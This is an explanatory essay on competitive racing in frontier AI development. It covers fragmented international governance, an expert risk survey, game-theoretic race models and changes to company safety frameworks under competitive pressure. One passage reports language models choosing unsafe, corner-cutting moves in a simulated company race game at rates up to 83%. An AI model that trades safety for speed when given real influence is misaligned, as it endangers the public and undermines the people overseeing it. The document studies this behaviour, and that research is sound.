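# Fragmented AI governance and the risk of an arms race between companies and armed forces

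## Who is competing, who makes the rules, and what the risk is

In an AI race, developers or states gain by reaching a level of AI capability before their rivals. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability AI has reached. Governments compete to use AI in their economies and armed forces. Many researchers fear that this competition leads people to deploy AI before it is safe, and that international rules are too weak and scattered to prevent it.

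### Three kinds of competition

Companies compete for customers, capital and skilled staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to valuations of many billions of dollars and ever-larger pay packages, and argues that a company has reason to beat its competitors whatever its stated mission. A company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a less cautious one, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. As early as 2018, OpenAI worried in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stages of development.

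States compete for military advantage and economic weight. In an arms race, each state builds up military power because the other does. The cause is often a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind even if nobody wants a war. AI fits this pattern well because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Unlike a missile silo, a large computing centre may serve hospitals, code-breakers or both, and a wary rival will tend to plan for the worse case. Leading AI development is also concentrated in two countries. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

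Companies and armed forces depend on each other. Companies own most frontier models and employ most of the people who can build them, so an armed force that wants such a model usually has to buy access to it. In return, the company gets money, a customer unlikely to go bankrupt, and sometimes data that no civilian client could supply. Companies compete for these contracts and armed forces compete for suppliers, though the exchange is not itself a race. It also carries technical risk between civilian and military uses. Bengio and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a single model, a fault in it can appear in all of them. They are writing about healthcare, finance and education, but the same reasoning applies to military uses.

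A remedy for one of these relationships may do nothing for another. Liability law, for example, can make a company more careful with its customers without changing a defence ministry's timetable. Military money could relieve the commercial pressure on a company to move quickly, or it could bring in a buyer that wants results sooner than commercial customers do.

### The claim in four links

The argument that competition leads to unsafe AI runs as follows:

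1. Being first pays.
2. Hurry cuts safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power a developer spends on making a system less likely to cause harm.
3. Companies and armed forces therefore deploy systems that fail or that people misuse.
4. No international rule interrupts the process.

Evidence that leaders keep their customers, or hold a military edge that rivals cannot soon copy, would support the idea that being first brings lasting rewards. Evidence that rivals can imitate the leader quickly and cheaply, or that customers switch supplier with every new release, would count against it. But people race because of the rewards they expect, and a mistaken belief in a decisive lead can start a race just as easily as a correct one. Proof that the rewards are small would therefore show that racing is foolish, but not that nobody is doing it.

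It is harder to establish how hurry affects safety effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a collective-action problem, in which each competitor acts sensibly and all end up less safe, but adds that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers have to establish the effect in each setting. Good evidence would be a record of a company shortening tests or dropping a commitment because a rival was about to release something. Formal models and laboratory games can show that the incentive to neglect safety is coherent. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe moves brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. This is milder than the race people fear, in which much of the damage would fall on outsiders.

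Evidence against a link between competition and weaker safety effort would be safety effort that holds steady or grows as competition sharpens, perhaps because buyers pay for reliability. There is some evidence of this. In 2025, a year of intense competition, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. But a published plan doesn't show how much effort a company puts into safety, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well voluntary measures last. Companies' own remarks about the pressure are weak evidence too. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the information company Wolters Kluwer warning, about other companies, that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

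A company may also put little effort into safety because it does not care much about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) rightly lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics, because a monopolist can also skimp on testing. Anyone who blames competition has to show that the company would have done more without a rival.

The best evidence that reduced effort leads to harm would be an incident that investigators can trace to a skipped test or a flaw the developer already knew about. A failure that a careful developer would also have missed does not support the argument, and neither does an unsafe system that a buyer or regulator stopped in time. Misuse needs to be assessed separately, because a person may do harm with a system that works exactly as its designers intended. In those cases, investigators would need to ask whether more time would have produced safeguards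 that made the misuse harder.

The last link in the argument is the claim that international rules do not restrain the competitors. A single case in which such a rule changed a release date or a weapons purchase would count against it. Evidence that the rules cover the wrong systems, or that nobody checks compliance, would support it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but finds this hard to repeat beyond its borders, where no common rule binds every competitor. A company or state that restrains itself alone loses ground to its rivals. A common rule would slow them all down together, provided each believes that the others comply.

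Competition seldom causes a disaster by itself. Grey and Segerie call it a "risk amplifier" because it makes other harms more likely by pushing systems into use before adequate testing. A cyberattack that uses a hastily released model counts primarily as a cyberattack, even if the rush to release the model contributed to it. The harm from racing is therefore difficult to count, which matters for the expert estimates below.

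### Governance fragmentation

A regime is the set of bodies, treaties and practices by which states govern one subject. Chemical weapons have a fairly compact regime, with a main treaty and an inspectorate, while AI has many partial ones. This is an example of governance fragmentation, in which many bodies with different members, scopes and legal force make rules on the same subject.

AI governance is split among separate frameworks. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, China has its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies runs a reporting scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a growing number of such frameworks, most of them voluntary or limited to principles, with little enforcement. A developer can face several sets of expectations about one product and none about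 another. It can also move to wherever the rules are lightest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Because rules already exist, somebody has to decide which body's rule prevails or find the gaps between them, rather than write the first rule.

Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can take years when governments have different priorities. Several bodies may also learn faster than one. Whether these advantages of fragmentation outweigh the gaps it leaves in the rules depends on the subject. In a race, the gaps probably matter more than usual, because one competitor outside the rules gives all the others a reason to abandon them.

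Some economists use "fragmentation" to mean the number of firms among which an industry is split. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that fragmentation in this sense shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. The number of firms can vary independently of how fragmented the rules are. For example, ten companies may all answer to one regulator. From here on, "fragmentation" refers to rules.

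### Treaty terms

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, which are called its parties. Signing is usually not enough to become a party. For most arms treaties, a state must also ratify, or formally confirm its consent, often after a vote in parliament. A treaty on AI would likewise bind states directly, and would affect companies only through national law, once their governments passed a statute, set a licence condition or changed a contract.

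A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one. States can often accept one protocol and decline another. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works this way, with separate protocols for incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. States now use the CCW to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

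Under a consensus rule, any state can block a text by objecting to it. This keeps major military powers in the talks, since other states cannot outvote them, but it also lets a state that dislikes the whole project stay and prevent a result.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that others comply. It ranges from exchanging written reports to more intrusive factory inspections. Legally binding treaties do not always provide for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are both binding, but only the latter has an inspectorate. Other texts, such as the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023, are not legally binding. Governments can agree on such texts quickly, and some serve as a basis for later law, but a state that ignores one risks at most damage to its reputation.

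### What 272 experts believed in late 2025

Nobody has measured how serious the danger is, and the most systematic estimate comes from a survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Experts gave estimates only for risks they said they knew about, so 68 gave estimates for "competitive dynamics" and 155 for "governance failure".

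For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to apply the highest level where several types of harm were possible. A purely financial loss above $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic, though it is far less severe than human extinction.

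The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, on par with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Level 3 on the scale covers up to 99 deaths, and level 4 up to a million. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as before and add no measures aimed at AI. They put the chance for governance failure, meaning regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, at about 14%.

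| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | between 5% and 10% |

*Mean expert estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, from Saeri and colleagues.*

Saeri and colleagues stress that these are averaged beliefs, not measured frequencies. The interval reflects variation among the experts on the panel, so a narrow one would not mean that they were right. The numbers may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and in earlier studies subject experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Only nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, so few were judging the competition from the inside.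 When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. An expert who doubted that racing reduces safety could say so only by lowering the estimate of harm. The answers therefore show how bad informed people think an unsafe race would be. They are not independent evidence that racing makes AI less safe, and they do not separate companies from armed forces. The estimates for competitive dynamics and governance failure also cannot be added together, because the same disaster may be counted under both. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it causes "racing dynamics and unsafe deployment practices".

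The fall to 7% with mitigations is among the largest in the study. Experts may think a race is easier to mitigate than, say, the misuse of dangerous capabilities, but a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and the survey's design makes it impossible to separate the two explanations. The survey described the mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so each expert imagined a different package. One expert who was hopeful about industry suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, which would need only "a little bit of coordination", but was "less certain about the situation at the international level". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, gives a reason for that doubt: the world may still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and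 others do not.

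## Models of how racing reduces safety effort

The experts in that survey assumed that racing leads to unsafe releases. Game theorists have tried to work out under what conditions it would. They describe the competitors with a few numbers, such as how far ahead the leader is or how likely a safety shortcut is to cause harm, and calculate what each competitor would do in its own interest.

### A lead buys safety

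*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

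A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the follower lets a leader with safety s win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, for an expected payoff of about s − D. It therefore gains by cutting when s − D > s(1 − e), that is, when s > D/e. If the leader sets s above D/e, the follower has reason to undercut it, and the leader would then have to cut in turn. The leader therefore settles at s = D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its choice alone.

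If the technology and a lead of D = 0.3 are held fixed, the risk of disaster depends on e, the teams' dislike of losing. At e = 1 the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, so the risk is 70%. At e = 0.5 it chooses s = 0.6 and the risk is 40%. At e = 0.3 it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

The more capable team wins in each case, so the lost safety does not change who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this version of the model and gives a formula for a firm's average payoff in which every term rises with expected safety, so all the firms would gain if all of them took full precautions. But at e = 1 and D = 0.3, a follower facing a completely safe leader could raise its expected payoff from 0 to almost 0.7 by taking fewer precautions, so an unenforced promise to take full precautions would not hold.

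Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks for µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
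|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

*Probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the top two, and the leading team puts less effort into safety when that gap is smaller. With µ = 2, the average gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

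Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has little reason to cut safety slightly, because it cannot tell whether doing so would win the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a careless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival gives up safety no matter how strong both teams are. However, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a strong and therefore careful winner becomes more likely.

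### Safe and unsafe moves, round by round

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but real competitors choose repeatedly and see some of what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round a player moves either SAFE, which lowers its payoff and advances it one step, or UNSAFE, which does not lower its payoff and advances it v steps (v > 1). Every round brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish wins a large prize. A player that always moves UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that does so half the time loses everything with probability p/2. A regulator may also catch an UNSAFE move and cancel that round's benefit.

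The players in the simulation copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, two UNSAFE players earn v(1 − p) times as much as two SAFE ones, because they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off SAFE if p is above 1 − 1/v. SAFE needs a higher p to spread, because an UNSAFE player takes the whole prize when it races a SAFE one. Against one opponent of each kind, a SAFE player collects half a prize in total, while an UNSAFE player collects one and a half, multiplied by v(1 − p). SAFE therefore earns more only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

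With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, players are careful because of the danger alone, so a regulator adds nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.78, UNSAFE play spreads even though all players would do better if everyone were careful, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, UNSAFE play also spreads, but it earns players more, so a rule against it would reduce their earnings. Adding players widens the range in which regulation helps, because a single reckless competitor can take the prize.

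When the prize is distant, the benefits of each round matter most and careful strategies do well. Han and colleagues find that players can be too cautious in this case, so lighter monitoring raises average payoffs where the risk is low.

"Better off" here refers only to the players. In the basic game a setback hurts only the reckless player, and an extension spreads the damage among the competitors but not to the public. If bystanders were harmed too, society would want caution at risks well below 0.33. The finding that regulation can hurt therefore applies only to ventures whose failures harm no one but the competitors.

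### How people and language models play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people recruited online play a version of this game. Each participant ran a company against one rival. An UNSAFE move advanced the company by 1.5 steps and a SAFE move by one. If both players chose SAFE, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose UNSAFE, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units but risked losing all their earnings. The probability of that loss rose with the player's share of UNSAFE moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

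The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their moves either, but the rival's last move did. For a player who was level and had just played SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. Falling behind also made people more likely to play UNSAFE, though this result was weaker and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis.

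The researchers had not planned these last analyses. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment does not compare racing with working alone. Two UNSAFE players earned twice as much per round as two SAFE ones, so some participants may have chosen UNSAFE for the money rather than to beat their rival.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), seven language models played the same game against copies of themselves. The paper compares 420 model records with 340 human ones over the first five rounds. People played UNSAFE 56% of the time. The models' shares ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven patterns of play. Humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

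These percentages are poor evidence about how a model would behave if it had real influence over a company's plans. Telling a model that it was bold rather than cautious raised its UNSAFE share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore doubtful substitutes for people in such experiments.

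### When two companies can pause together

In the models described so far, players could choose how careful to be, but they could not stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. They ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper in the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development.

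In the model, a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate g, slower than full speed (set at 1). There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

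Two companies that are level with each other and with the threshold can race, or they can advance together at the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Racing makes both faster by 1 − g, but because each company's progress hurts the other, their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). The companies race if the hazard of racing, suitably averaged over time, is lower than this. A company that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down against a rival that never will is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

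Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last, because each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies prefer pacing. But in one of the paper's examples, a company that is slightly ahead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once.

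Pacing can involve one company pausing or both. When one is ahead, it may pause until its rival or the safety threshold reaches it, while the company behind races to catch up. Companies that are level and slightly above the threshold both pause, then advance together once safety catches up. If they are already far above it, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race on. Restraint may therefore no longer be worthwhile for companies that delay it too long.

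Restraint is easier in this model when the danger is greater, safety research is faster, or companies are more patient. The companies most likely to race are those that think the danger is small. Companies in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted society's losses.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a rival sees a company's progress only when the company deploys a model, after a delay L, the company can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival reacts. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and well above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the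 nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

### How much a race might cost

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a similar problem with dates and probabilities. Three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

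The companies hurry for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each takes into account only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. Second, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan combines them in a "hurdle", the cut in total hazard needed to make one more month of delay worthwhile. If the three companies acted as one, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, the ordinary cost of waiting for money. For a company in the race, it is 8.3%, which includes the same 0.25%, another 0.5% because the company ignores two-thirds of the hazard, and 7.5% because delay worsens its odds of winning the prize.

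| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

*Results of Gan's model with its main set of assumptions.*

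The common rule here is the single research share that would earn the companies the most in total. That share is 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a ban on capability research. Governments might more plausibly agree on the arrangement in the last row, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe near one in two.

If only one company cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety but there is no speed limit, the racers move all the rest into capability research and the probability is still 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would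 not slow the race.

More competitors make things worse: the probability is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication would slow companies to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. If every company published every capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each company would weigh the whole hazard instead of a third of it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own.

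All these figures rest on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest in the model to produce that result. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced for the reasons Gan gives, but it cannot be evidence that they race.

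Some of these conclusions depend more on the inputs than others. If the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but that is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the main case's 69. The importance of the contest is less certain. In the main case, it explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the shared hazard, but 39% if Gan removes it afterwards. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, even the strongest contest doesn't make companies race as hard as Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but anyone who thinks they are about right has little reason to accept the headline numbers.

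### Whether transparency helps

Governments and campaigners often recommend transparency to reduce racing, but models differ on whether it helps. In Armstrong's model, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint is harder to sustain when capability is hidden. In Gan's, ideal publication ends the race.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what competitors learn and what they can do in response. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is and then choose once, so they cannot reward restraint or respond to a breach of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, and the fear of a response restrains them. In Gan's model, companies share their research, which removes the lead they were racing for. Participants in the online experiment saw all their rival's moves. UNSAFE play led to UNSAFE replies,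 and a SAFE rival made a return to SAFE play more likely.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a company with solid evidence that its own model is dangerous. Publishing the evidence lets others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a rival may read the warning as a sign that the company is ahead. If the rival thinks it can still catch up, it may work faster even though it fully believes the warning. Companies with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if rivals speed up, so they withhold warnings more often.

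Paying companies to report does not solve the problem. In a wide range of cases, a larger reward brings more warnings, which would look like success to an official who counted only reports, but it also makes a rival more likely to accelerate after each warning. Doubling a company's total benefit from reporting quadruples the overall chance of acceleration.

Ding finds that warnings lower the risk on balance when a company's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because it will then speak up only when it expects the warning to do more good than harm. Rewards can lead a company to warn even when it expects more harm than good, and Ding finds that a limited reward is worth offering only when the company itself has little to lose from an accident. A confidential channel to a smaller group, offered alongside public warnings, can also make rivals less likely to react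 to each public warning. These results are only theoretical so far. Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, but says that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Transparency therefore seems most useful when competitors have already agreed to some restraint. Keeping an agreement is safer when inspectors can reveal that a competitor is secretly speeding up development. Without an agreement, the leader may mainly learn from inspections how close its rival is.

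### Whether safety costs speed

Armstrong's model and the SAFE/UNSAFE game both assume that precautions slow a developer down. Some do, such as a month of testing before release, but others may improve the product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that advances in AI safety can also make systems more capable or more suitable for deployment. A company has a selfish reason to do this work even in a race. The same overlap can make rival states reluctant to share safety research, since it might help the other side build stronger AI.

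The risk of disaster in Armstrong's model depends heavily on how much precautions slow a team. Suppose full precautions slow a team only half as much, so that its score is c − s/2. The follower then has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader can choose s = 2D/e instead of D/e. With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, the same as if enmity had halved. If precautions don't slow the teams, they have no reason to skimp on safety. None of these models includes a measurement of the actual slowdown, which probably differs a great deal between, say, training a model to follow instructions reliably and holding back a finished model for further tests.

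Racing would still be dangerous if precautions required few resources, because safety research also takes time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would leave less time to make advanced AI safe and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same rate however fast the companies go. In Gan's main case, every company uses 5% of its computing power for safety whether it races or not. The probability of catastrophe is still 75% in the race and 5.8% under the common rule, largely because the rule gives safety researchers 69 months instead of 18.

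## What competition does to AI companies' safety commitments

Game theory can explain why a company might cut its safety effort to keep up with a rival, but finding out whether any company did requires examining the companies' own record. Much of that record consists of promises, mainly the frontier safety frameworks that companies publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and five other companies.

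### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make severe harm noticeably more likely. If the company's tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, it must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems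 without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to add strong safeguards to a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs them even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Company insiders decide how to apply safety commitments. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models. The board approves changes to the policy itself after consulting the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law, but most remain voluntary. A company that finds its own rule too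 expensive can therefore usually rewrite it.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take account of what their rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider marginal risk, the harm a new model adds to what existing models already make possible. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, an attacker can use that model instead. A second company's strict safeguards then prevent less harm than they otherwise would, and the company may still lose customers because of them.

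In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The conditions restrain OpenAI, especially the public announcement, which would let outsiders see when it used the clause. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

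Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the company take rivals' safeguards into account in ordinary release decisions. When a model crosses a threshold for misuse, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also judge its security against theft adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. It adds that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

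Google DeepMind has also tightened its rules in some ways. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the company began to assess some risks at a lower level of capability and raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

The marginal-risk argument is sound for a single release, but every company can use it. Once one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, each of the others can reason that its own model would add little risk, so the least careful company sets the standard. Even if that company later improves its safeguards, the others' weakly protected models may remain.

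Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

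The version in force since July 2026 includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
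| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

*Commitments related to competitors in Anthropic's policy, version 3.4.*

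The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's model, who uses a lead to take more safety precautions. The second resembles pacing, in which companies hold back together. But neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when people worry most about racing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and an April 2026 revision made clear that it remains free to do so, but the decision is left to the company's judgment at the time.

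Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company says it would have promised more if its rivals had been bound too.

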